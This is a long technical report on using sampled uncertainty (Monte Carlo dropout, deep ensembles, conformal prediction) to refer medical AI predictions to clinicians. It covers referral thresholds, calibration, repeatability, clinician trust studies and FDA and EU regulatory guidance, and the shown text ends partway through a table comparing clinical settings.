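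Averaging also made referral more effective in most cases. The error rate of the retained windows, averaged over all referral rates, fell from 5.4% to 2.6% with MultiSWAG on U-Sleep and from 5.5% to 3.6% with a deep ensemble on the CNN-GRU. Part of that gain comes from the averaged predictions being more accurate even before referral.

Most of the averaging methods also recognised shifted recordings better than a single network did, whereas every method in the retinal benchmark failed to recognise the Indian photographs as shifted. Sørensen and colleagues had the easier task because they averaged the entropy over a whole day, more than 20,000 windows, while Band and colleagues judged each photograph by itself. A hospital might likewise detect a new scanner more easily from a month of patients than from a single patient, provided that entropy rises on the new scanner's images.

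Two older sleep-scoring programs, each a single model, were even better at recognizing unfamiliar recordings, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88, but their calibration under shift was much worse than that of the deep ensembles. A model can therefore recognize unfamiliar recordings well without sampling, but this doesn't mean its probabilities are well calibrated.

Artefacts are stretches of recording spoiled by movement or electrical interference. A plain U-Sleep network was slightly more certain about them than about clean windows, so its AUC was 0.44. Langevin sampling raised the AUC to 0.66 but made no difference for the CNN-GRU, for which SWAG was more useful.

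Two people had independently scored the recordings from the outside laboratories, so the researchers could also test whether the models were more uncertain where the scorers disagreed. Uncertainty predicted disagreement fairly well, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77 for all the methods. But a single network already reached 0.75 or 0.76, and averaging did not systematically improve on that.

A possible reason is that human disagreement mostly reflects an ambiguous signal (aleatoric uncertainty), which a single network can express through an intermediate probability. Consistent with this, mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, generally predicted disagreement less well than total entropy. With the U-Sleep ensemble, the AUC was 0.69 for mutual information, 0.77 for total entropy and 0.80 for the aleatoric part. But the aleatoric part did not consistently beat total entropy across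 methods.

The shifted groups were small, and most differed from the training data in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the study whether the species, the laboratory or the electrodes did the most harm. The intervals for the ensembles are also too narrow, because the researchers drew every ensemble from the same pool of 20 networks. The study also left out dropout, which is a particular gap in this field because recent sleep-scoring studies that estimate epistemic uncertainty have mostly used it.

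### Choosing settings with data from the new clinic

No method handled every shift well. Dropout flagged its errors on severe retinopathy but largely missed them on the Indian photographs. Mean-field inference gave better referral results than dropout on the Indian photographs and worse results on severe disease. Deep ensembles fell between the two on the retinal photographs and were among the best methods on the rodent data. Hospitals seldom know in advance what will differ, so they can't just pick the method that suits their own shift.

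A modest number of labelled local cases can help. In a further experiment, Band and colleagues chose each method's settings using 733 Indian photographs together with American ones, but did not train on the Indian photographs. Averaged over all referral rates, dropout's accuracy on the Indian test set rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, and its AUC from 0.797 to 0.861. Its average accuracy on the American photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

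The benefit varied. An ensemble fitted by function-space variational inference, which compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights, improved its average accuracy in India by 3.4 points, to 94.3%. The deep ensemble did not improve there. On severe retinopathy, a similar procedure that included severe cases raised the deep ensemble's accuracy with no cases referred from 74.5% to 83.1%.

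The way the photographs were prepared also affected the uncertainty. Before training, the software subtracts the local average colour around each pixel to even out the lighting. It computes this average with a blur, and increasing the blur's standard deviation from 10 to 15 pixels raised the deep ensemble's AUC on the Indian photographs at 70% referral from 0.674 to 0.822. On the American photographs, the narrower blur tended to work better, so a developer without Indian data would have had no reason to widen it.

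## How should the uncertainty change what happens to the patient?

A clinic has to use the spread of the passes to decide whether to accept the model's answer, repeat the test or send the patient to a clinician. Patient B's five passes ranged from 16% to 99%, with an average of 60% and a predictive entropy of 0.673 nats. The developer first recalibrates the probability using labelled patients who were not in the training data, which lowers it only to 59%. The clinic then compares the new entropy, 0.677, with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, the program gives no answer for probabilities between about 29% and 71%, so Patient B gets none. A technician checks the photograph and retakes it if it is blurred. If the new photograph gives 5%, with an entropy of 0.199, the program reports no sight-threatening disease. If the first photograph was sharp, or the second result is also uncertain,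 an ophthalmologist examines the eye.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers can choose the threshold from a referral curve, which gives the error rate among accepted cases at each referral rate. The table is an invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom the model gets wrong.

| Patients referred, most uncertain first | Errors among them | Errors left among accepted patients | Error rate among accepted patients | Errors per 100 additional referrals |
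|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 8.3% | 25 |
| 200 | 42 | 58 | 7.3% | 17 |
| 333 | 60 | 40 | 6.0% | 14 |
| 500 | 76 | 24 | 4.8% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | – | 5 |

Referring the most uncertain third of patients finds 60 errors, compared with about 33 for random referral. The error rate among the 667 accepted patients falls from 10% to 6%. The other 40 errors carry no warning because those results look just like the 627 correct ones.

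Referral also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. The model is wrong about 18% of the referred patients. If clinicians misdiagnose 10% of them, 33 errors remain in that group, and the total falls from 100 to 73 rather than to 40. Referred patients are probably harder to diagnose than average, so clinicians' usual error rate may underestimate their errors on this group.

Staff time may determine how many patients a clinic refers for review. At three minutes per review, 333 reviews take about 17 hours. A clinic with five hours available can review 100 patients and find 25 errors. It could refer the same share of patients every day, but on a day with many difficult cases it would accept some model answers that it would have sent for review the day before. A fixed uncertainty threshold avoids this, but the workload varies, and after a change of camera or population the clinic may refer too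 few patients, as probably happened with the Indian retinal photographs.

### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

The curve counts all errors equally, but a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let p be the probability of disease, R the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed disease and F the cost of a false alarm. Accepting "no disease" has an expected cost of pM, and accepting "disease" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If the reviewing clinician is always right, referral is the best choice when both exceed R:

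R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If a review has a loss of 1 and either error has a loss of 10, the clinic should refer patients whose predicted probability of disease is between 10% and 90%. If a missed disease has a loss of 50 and a false alarm has a loss of 5, the range becomes 2% to 80%. The clinic then refers many patients who are probably healthy according to the model, and accepts more of its positive results without review.

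A single entropy threshold can't produce this range, because entropy is the same for probabilities of 2% and 98%. If one type of error is worse than the other, the clinic therefore needs two cut-offs on the averaged probability. It also needs low probabilities to be well calibrated. If patients with a predicted probability of 1% actually have the disease 4% of the time, the rule may classify them as healthy when it should refer them.

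### Recalibrating the probabilities

In temperature scaling, the developer divides the model's raw scores by a number T, chosen to give the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases. With two classes and T = 2, a score gap of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of the higher-scoring class falls from 98% to 88%. A T below 1 makes the model more confident.

With dropout, the result depends on whether temperature scaling is applied before or after the passes are averaged. Patients A and B both averaged 60%. Applying T = 2 to the averages reduces both to 55%. Applying it to each pass and then averaging gives 55% for Patient A but 59% for Patient B, so the ranking of patients can change. Developers should set the referral threshold after scaling, using the same procedure as in the clinic.

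Recalibration doesn't always help. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) combined three networks with 20 dropout passes each, and temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 2.3% to 0.8%. But in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) found that temperature scaling raised this error from 3.5% to 4.3% for a dropout network that outlined blood vessels in retinal photographs. That network was already well calibrated, and the developer had only four photographs for fitting the temperature.

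### Training the uncertainty to match correctness

The training penalty that Xu and colleagues added to variational inference tries to make wrong answers uncertain from the start. Its effect on each training image depends on whether the answer is right and whether the confidence, the highest class probability, is above 90%:

- For a right answer above 90%, it pushes the entropy towards the lowest value possible at that confidence.
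- For a right answer at or below 90%, it raises the confidence towards 90%.
- For a wrong answer above 90%, it lowers the confidence towards 90%.
- For a wrong answer at or below 90%, it pushes the entropy towards the highest value possible at that confidence.

With more than two classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If the top class of three has a probability of 60%, the entropy is 0.673 nats when one other class has the remaining 40%, and 0.950 nats when the other two classes split it equally.

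Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and what they call accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

| Task | Variational inference: accuracy | Variational inference: AvU | With the penalty: accuracy | With the penalty: AvU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, three classes | 95% | 0.43 | 97% | 0.90 |
| Retinopathy, all training data | 80% | 0.68 | 81% | 0.76 |
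| Retinopathy, a quarter of the data | 70% | 0.68 | 76% | 0.76 |
| Skin lesions, seven classes | 81% | 0.79 | 85% | 0.84 |

On the chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout had an accuracy of 93% and an AvU of 0.63. The penalty looks much better by AvU, but AvU is a poor guide when accuracy is high, because a network that is certain of every answer has an AvU equal to its accuracy. A 97% accurate network could score 0.97 without ever flagging an error.

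On the chest X-rays, the gap in average entropy between wrong and right answers grew from 0.26 to 0.45 nats, compared with 0.34 for dropout. On the full retinal data, it shrank from 0.51 to 0.46. The penalty made the right answers more certain, but the average entropy of the wrong ones also fell, from 0.85 to 0.65. A clinic that kept its old threshold would probably have caught fewer errors.

Another weakness of the chest result is that the pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal images came from different public collections, so the network may have partly learned to recognise which collection an image came from. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the accuracy as a measure of diagnostic performance.

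After training, they also applied two temperatures, one to sharpen confident predictions and one to soften doubtful ones. This widened the chest X-ray gap to 0.51 but raised the expected calibration error from 0.56% to 1.00%, whereas ordinary temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.39%. Ordinary temperature scaling is the better choice for a clinic that uses the probabilities to weigh the consequences of its decisions.

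### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It can be added to any trained classifier, including one that averages dropout passes. In *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023) compared it with dropout and another method on skin lesions and blood cells, and preferred conformal prediction for safety-critical decisions.

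The developer needs N labelled calibration cases that played no part in training, and chooses an acceptable miss rate, α. A common version works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true diagnosis.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

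With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.65, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%. Patient B, at 59% for disease and 41% for no disease, gets both, so the clinic refers the case. A patient at 95% for disease gets only "disease".

If no two scores are equal, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(N + 1)

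The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new patient would be equally likely to appear in any order. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 positions among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if dropout approximates the posterior poorly or the probabilities are miscalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

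If a new camera makes the model give true diagnoses lower probabilities, the new scores tend to fall near the top of the order. The sets then miss more than 10% of diagnoses, and the output doesn't show it. The hospital would need calibration cases from the new camera.

The guarantee is also only an average over all patients. If 900 healthy patients have 94% coverage and 100 diseased patients have 54%, overall coverage is still 90%. Nor does the guarantee apply separately to the accepted cases. With two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both is never wrong, so every miss occurs in a patient whose answer the clinic accepts. If a third of 1,000 patients get a set with both diagnoses, 90% coverage allows about 100 misses among the other 667, an error rate of 15%. Limiting the misses to 40, as in the referral example, requires 96% coverage.

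In the white blood cell study, Mehmood and colleagues measured coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. These shortfalls are small, but the 1,282 calibration images came from only about six patients and the 3,205 test images from 16 others. Images from one patient resemble each other, so it is doubtful that the images are exchangeable.

The coverage targets were also too low for the classifier, which was about 99% accurate. Coverage can fall below accuracy only if some prediction sets exclude even the most probable class, which leaves them empty. At the 80% target, at least 19% of the images must have had an empty set. A laboratory could send these images to a person for review, but the classifier's answers would mostly be correct.

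### Deciding which parts of an image to check

When a network outlines a structure, a clinician may need to check only part of the image. Maganti trained a network to outline retinal vessels, then compared rules for choosing which pixels to refer to a clinician. The uncertainty came from either 30 dropout passes or test-time augmentation with six flips and rotations.

One rule used a fixed threshold for all images, and another referred the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image. A third multiplied the uncertainty u by the closeness of the probability p to 50%:

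score = u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

A pixel with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets a score of 0.048 if p is 52% and 0.008 if p is 92%. The table shows the share of pixels referred and the relative fall in the error rate among the rest. In the earlier example, referring a third of the patients lowers the error rate among the rest by 40% in relative terms.

| Rule | Dropout: referred | Dropout: fall in error rate | Augmentation: referred | Augmentation: fall in error rate |
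|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Most uncertain quarter of each image | 25.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Uncertainty times closeness to 50% | 10.9% | 48.8% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With dropout, the combined score reduced the error rate by nearly twice as much as the fixed threshold did, while referring a third as many pixels. Much of this gain may come from the probability itself, because the dropout uncertainty was mutual information, which can be low for a borderline pixel if all the passes agree. Maganti treated the plain network as having no uncertainty score, so the study doesn't show how well the probability's closeness to 50% would have worked alone.

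The comparison with augmentation is also weak evidence against dropout. The network had dropout only just before its final layer, and the test set contained 20 photographs. The AUC for finding wrong pixels with 30 dropout passes is 0.722 in the main results but 0.838 in a comparison of different numbers of passes. Maganti's more general warning, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that no rule based on uncertainty will refer a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background.

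### Checking outlines while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the treatment plan to the day's scan while the patient lies on the couch. They have to check the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs quickly, because the anatomy can shift in the meantime. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that labels each outline on each MRI slice "acceptable" or "revision required". It ran 30 dropout passes in 13.1 milliseconds per slice. The test patients had about 114 outlines each, so a full check would take around 1.5 seconds.

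The researchers based the threshold on a target for recall, the share of faulty outlines that the network detects. They sorted the validation outlines from most to least certain and set the threshold where cumulative recall dropped below 98%. For the prostate, the threshold was 0.92 on an entropy scale from 0 to 1. On the test patients, 3.2% of prostate slices exceeded it and would go to a clinician. Recall among the rest was 98.6%.

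The prostate is the target of the radiation, so a missed fault there is especially harmful. Raising the recall target to 100% lowered the threshold to 0.11. The network then caught every faulty prostate outline in the test slices it decided itself, but 33.9% of the slices needed manual review. Going from 98.6% to 100% recall took about ten times as many reviews. Clinicians would also have to correct the slices that the network confidently marked for revision.

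Yan and colleagues created the faulty outlines in this study by shifting, enlarging, shrinking or roughening approved ones, and tested equal numbers of good and faulty outlines. Before any referral, the network detected 97.3% of faulty prostate outlines, and 85.7% of its alarms were correct. If one outline in ten were faulty, only about 40% of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Real faults may also be harder to detect, so a hospital would need to reset the threshold using its own faulty outlines.

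### Giving the uncertainty to a software agent

Hauke and colleagues also tested whether a software agent could use dropout uncertainty to make better decisions. Their classifier looked for eight findings on chest radiographs, and dropout had slightly raised its AUC for detecting errors, from 0.74 to 0.77. The average spread across dropout passes fell as the training set grew and rose when the network began to overfit. Dropout behaved less well in the radiotherapy outcome study.

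The agent, built on the language model GPT-5.1, considered 500 test cases. For each finding, it either accepted the classifier's answer or ordered another step, such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan. One version of the agent received the predictions and their standard deviations across the dropout passes, with typical values for comparison. Another received a yes/no flag for elevated risk, which a small statistical model computed from the same two quantities. Two other versions received no dropout information.

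The agent ordered another step for 63% of the classifier's errors when it was given the raw numbers and for 79% when it was given the flag. Among findings with above-median dropout uncertainty, the share of confident misdiagnoses (wrong answers that the agent accepted) fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

Most of the fall in confident misdiagnoses came from the agent accepting fewer answers. It ordered another step for 66% of the unreliable findings when given the raw numbers and 84% when given the flag. If all these percentages refer to the same findings, 25% of the accepted answers were wrong with the raw numbers and 17% with the flag. If 25% had still been wrong with the flag, accepting fewer answers would alone have reduced confident misdiagnoses to about 4% of the findings.

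A flag based on the predicted probability alone also helped, raising the share of errors the agent caught by 11 percentage points compared with showing the raw probability. Much of the benefit therefore came from presenting a decision instead of numbers, which doesn't require sampling. The flag's threshold maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ignores that some errors do more harm than others, so a hospital might choose a different threshold.

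No clinicians took part, and GPT-5.1 also wrote the request note for each case.

### What clinicians do with uncertainty

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed dropout uncertainty to physicians. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 MRI cases in which a network had outlined the infection, half of them with a coloured map of the uncertainty. With the map, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they reviewed the cases faster. The map marked the wrong regions in 80% of instances where the network had clearly failed.

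These results don't show that the physicians made better decisions, because Duan and colleagues measured trust, perceived quality and time. Higher trust is useful only when the outline is right, and a faster review could mean that physicians directed their attention better or that they checked less.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how confidence scores affected 28 healthcare professionals diagnosing breast cancer cases in a web experiment. High scores increased trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made participants agree with the system less often and take longer. A referral system needs the caution that low scores prompted, but high scores discouraged participants from checking cases where the system could be confidently wrong.

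In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was wrong. The 40 unflagged errors in the referral example could therefore do harm even if a clinician looks at every patient.

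A warning may also work better if it comes with a reason. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested this with medical experts, using uncertainty scores from a method that doesn't sample weights. Adding an explanation of which inputs caused the uncertainty reduced the experts' confidence in wrong predictions and increased it in correct ones, compared with showing the scores alone. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and the explanation attributed much of the uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist responded that they needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did.

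## Under what conditions is sampling suitable for clinical decision support?

A hospital or manufacturer can check six conditions before letting sampled uncertainty affect patient care. The uncertainty score has to detect errors better than the model's output without sampling, and remain reliable on local patients and after foreseeable changes. The extra passes through the model have to fit the time available, someone has to be available to review flagged patients, and the same scan should get the same answer every time. Staff have to track referrals and errors after installation.

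### A better signal than the plain output

Sampling is worth the extra passes only if it outperforms the plain softmax output, which it doesn't always do. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, describes a study of breast cancer tissue slides in which dropout did no better than the softmax output, while ensembles ranked higher.

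To check this condition, a developer takes labelled cases not used in training, uses each score to refer the same number of patients, and counts the errors that only one score catches. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 patients, and the developer refers 200 patients by each score. Dropout catches 42 errors and the plain output catches 38. If both catch the same 28 errors, dropout alone catches 14 and the plain output alone catches 10. With two equally good scores, a split at least this uneven would occur about 54% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that dropout is better. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time.

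In its January 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. It warns that the intervals are too narrow if the analysis ignores the similarity between observations from the same patient.

### Local patients and foreseeable changes

Dropout's uncertainty scores worked on American retinal photographs but largely failed on Indian ones, so a good result on the manufacturer's own data is not enough to show that they will work elsewhere. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for separate results by patient group, site and equipment, and for tests of reasonably foreseeable changes in the input where the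 risk warrants them.

A hospital can test the software itself by running it while staff work as usual, without anyone seeing the scores. Specialists then label a random sample of the cases the model would have accepted. If they find no errors among 300 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted cases is below 1%. With 100 error-free cases, the limit is 3%. A hospital that expects to replace its cameras should include images from the new cameras in the test. Artificially blurred images are a poor substitute because a new camera changes more than sharpness.

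The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before analysing them. It describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect skin disease. The app that rejects more images looks more accurate, but some of the rejected images may have been good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA suggests checking the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as a failure.

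In the same way, a referral threshold can make a model look better than it is. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the model was right about 627 of the 667 patients it accepted, or 94%. Counting all 333 referred patients as failures lowers this to 63%, which is deliberately harsh because the model was right about 90% of patients overall. But a buyer who sees only the 94% can't tell how often the software will leave the decision to staff.

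### Enough time for the passes

Passes can run in parallel only while the server has spare capacity. A hospital should therefore measure the time from a scan's arrival to its result on its own server at the busiest hour, and look at the slowest 1% of cases as well as the average.

The manufacturer also has to decide what the software does if time runs out after, say, 12 of 30 passes. Referring the patient to a clinician is safer than using the 12 completed passes. Small samples underestimate mutual information on average, so with a threshold chosen for 30 passes, the software would refer too few patients.

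### Someone to review the flagged cases

A flag is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a day and the software flags 20% of them on average. If the flags are independent, a team that can review 50 patients a day will fall behind on about 3% of days. But flags are often not independent, since a dirty lens can affect a whole morning's photographs. The clinic should therefore check its capacity against the days with the most flags in the silent run.

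The reviewers also have to make better decisions with the flag than without it. The FDA describes reader studies as the usual main test for imaging software that assists clinicians. These studies compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. A study of sampled uncertainty needs a third group that sees the model's answers without the flags, because an improvement could otherwise come entirely from the answers.

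### The same answer for the same scan

Monte Carlo dropout normally draws new random masks on each run, so processing the same scan twice gives two slightly different averages. Near a threshold, this difference can determine whether a clinician sees the patient.

Suppose a clinic reviews every patient whose average predicted probability of disease is at least 10%. For one patient, the probabilities from individual passes have a long-run average of 12% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 20 passes then has a standard error of 2.2 points, so in about 19% of 20-pass runs the average falls below 10% and the clinic doesn't review the patient. The table gives the chance that two runs lead to different decisions, for patients with the same standard deviation but different long-run averages.

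| Long-run average | 20 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| 11% | 44% | 27% | 3% |
| 12% | 30% | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 15% | 3% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

More passes reduce the number of patients affected, but patients very close to the threshold can still get different answers.

A manufacturer can make the results repeat exactly by drawing one set of masks and using it for every scan. It can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but the software then has to reset the generator before each scan, or the masks will depend on how many scans came before. A software update or a different processor can also produce different masks from the same seed. Storing the masks avoids this, although small rounding differences between processors can remain.

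Both remedies hide the sampling error without reducing it. If 20 stored masks give a result of 9.5% for the patient whose long-run average is 12%, every rerun will repeat the error. Stored masks can also shift the results of many similar patients in the same direction, whereas fresh masks affect each patient independently. A developer can measure this by running the validation cases with ten sets of masks and reporting how many decisions change. The developer should then pick one set at random before the final test, because picking the set with the best results would make the software look better than it is. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because their networks don't change between runs.

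### Two images of the same patient

Fixed masks make repeated runs on one image agree, but a second photograph of the same patient can still produce a different score. The FDA uses "repeatability" for the agreement of repeated measurements under the same conditions, and "reproducibility" for agreement under different, pre-specified conditions, such as another operator or device. It suggests summarising both with the standard deviation of the output for each patient. Drawing new masks for each run increases this standard deviation. For example, if new photographs alone give a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the masks alone give 2.2, the total is 3.7.

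Even without dropout, a network can give very different answers for repeat images of the same patient. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, show two photographs of the same precancerous cervix from one visit. A network without dropout scored one 0.01 (normal) and the other 0.98 (precancer).

The researchers tested whether averaging dropout passes would help in four grading tasks: knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, cervical cancer screening, breast density on mammograms, and retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. For each task they trained four types of model, with and without dropout, and averaged 50 passes for the dropout versions. The table shows how often different images of the same patient received different grades, first from the model without dropout and then from the dropout average.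 It omits the fourth type, which predicted ordered grades.

| Task | Two classes | Three to five classes | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5%, 2% | 25%, 10% | 19%, 14% |
| Cervical screening | 23%, 13% | 38%, 24% | 31%, 19% |
| Breast density | 22%, 19% | 54%, 45% | 39%, 40% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | 31%, 25% | 23%, 23% | 16%, 47% |

Across the three types of classifier, the disagreement rate fell by an average of 7 percentage points. The 95% limits of agreement, which describe how far apart the scores for one patient's images can be, narrowed by 16% of the full scale. In most cases, the classifiers also became more accurate. The improvement was greatest near the boundaries between classes, where the ordinary networks tended to switch abruptly from one confident prediction to another.

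A post also titled *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* gives the example of a knee X-ray that an expert had graded 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ordinary network's scores for the X-ray and its mirror image differed by 2.01. With dropout, the difference was 0.09.

Averaging gave no consistent benefit for models that predicted a continuous score. With averaging, the continuous-score model for retinopathy of prematurity had almost triple the disagreement rate, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 79%. The cervical result is also unsatisfactory, because even with dropout, 13% of patients got different answers from different photographs in the simplest, two-class test.

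The size of the improvement in repeatability is uncertain too, because Lemay and colleagues trained each model only once. The second knee image was always a mirror image of the first, which is an easier test than a new X-ray. The breast and eye comparisons used different views, which made them harder than a simple repeat. Training with dropout improved repeatability even without sampling, so sampling accounts for only part of the gain. Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 sampling passes.

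These results support using the average of the passes as the prediction. They don't show that the spread of the passes identifies wrong answers, so a hospital still has to test that separately.

### Monitoring after installation

Cameras, patients and staff habits change after installation, so the hospital needs to track both the referral rate and the errors among patients whose predictions were accepted. The referral rate is easy to measure but can be misleading, because a model can become more certain while making more errors, as happened with dropout on the Indian photographs.

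Specialists have to check a random sample of accepted patients to measure the errors, because nobody would otherwise review these patients. Suppose the usual error rate is 6% and they check 100 patients a month. An alarm set at 11 or more errors would go off by chance about once in 27 months. If the error rate doubled to 12%, the alarm would go off in about two out of every three months. A clinic with a lower error rate, or one that needs a faster warning, has to check more patients. Clinics should also separate the results by camera and site so that the average doesn't hide one failing machine.

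The FDA's suggested monitoring plans cover changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour, as well as faults in the data pipeline. The FDA generally doesn't require manufacturers to submit such a plan for a 510(k), the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it can make a plan a condition of approval for devices that go through full premarket approval.

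Monitoring may show that the referral threshold has to change, and a manufacturer can describe that change in advance in a predetermined change control plan. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Congressional Research Service explains that changes consistent with such a plan don't need a supplementary application if the approved device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

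### What regulators ask for

In its draft, the FDA addresses uncertainty without asking for a Bayesian method. It says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs is important for interpreting them, and that repeatability and reproducibility studies can help to quantify this uncertainty. Manufacturers should explain how they chose any thresholds and whether they calibrated the output. Labels should list known limitations and explain any extra measures displayed with the result. The public summary of a device should describe the statistical confidence of its predictions, with measures of uncertainty where applicable. Hospitals can check this summary to find out whether and how a product reports uncertainty.

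A 95% confidence interval of 85% to 91% for a device's sensitivity describes how precisely a study measured the share of diseased patients that the device detects. The interval concerns average performance, so a clinician can't use it to judge whether the device's answer for one patient is doubtful. Sampling a network's weights can't replace this interval, and a manufacturer can calculate it without sampling.

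None of this binds manufacturers yet. "Should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required, and the document was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finishing the guidance a top priority for the following 12 months.

A separate, final FDA document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. According to an article in the National Law Review, software that interprets images or signals will probably be regulated as a device. Adding an uncertainty score therefore does not exempt a network that reads retinal photographs or chest X-rays.

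One requirement for software that works from ordinary clinical records is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to another article in the National Law Review, the FDA considers both time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether the clinician can do so. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical". Sampling probably doesn't help a manufacturer meet the review requirement, because the spread of the passes doesn't show which symptoms or measurements led to the recommendation.

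The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The software's instructions must state its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. People must be able to interpret and override its output, and the design must account for their tendency to rely on it too much. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until 2 August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force. Neither the Act nor the EU's Medical Device Regulation prescribes a Bayesian method, but the Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already requires software to be repeatable and reliable enough for its intended use.

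In 2021, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for good machine learning practice. These include considering the combined performance of clinicians and software, giving users clear information, and monitoring the software after deployment. They too leave the choice of uncertainty method to the manufacturer.

### What researchers have tested

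Most of the research concerns stored medical images. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on imaging. Half the imaging studies used MRI, nearly always of the brain or central nervous system. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method. Of the other six studies, five predicted the properties or effects of chemical compounds, and only one forecast the course of patients' diseases.

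Kurz and colleagues found 320 potentially relevant publications from 2016 to 2021 and analysed 22 on image classification. Dropout and ensembles were again the most common methods. Five of the studies examined diabetic retinopathy using photographs from a public competition, so they are less independent than five studies from five hospitals would be.

Neither review could establish which method is best. Loftus and colleagues couldn't combine the results statistically because the studies reported them so differently. Kurz and colleagues describe two studies by the same lead researcher, one on breast cancer and one on COVID-19, that can't be compared because they used different measures.

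The reviews contain even less evidence about effects on care. Loftus and colleagues note that the studies rarely used uncertainty to build trust among patients or clinicians, and Kurz and colleagues leave cooperation between software and human experts to future research. Neither review's summary table describes a trial in which the score determined patients' treatment.

Both reviews date from 2022. Duan and colleagues' later test with physicians and Hauke and colleagues' test with a software agent went somewhat further, but neither measured patient outcomes. A prospective trial could randomly assign clinic days to normal care, the model alone, or the model with flags, and count missed diseases and delays. It would also measure the workload under real conditions, including days when many flags arrive at once.

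### Three clinical settings

Some parts of a hospital can meet these conditions more easily than others. The table compares analysing retinal screening photographs overnight, outlining organs and tumours for radiotherapy, and ranking emergency patients by urgency.

| Condition | Overnight screening | Radiotherapy planning | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for comparing sampling with the plain output | Graders' diagnoses | Outlines that clinicians have corrected | True urgency, often known only later |
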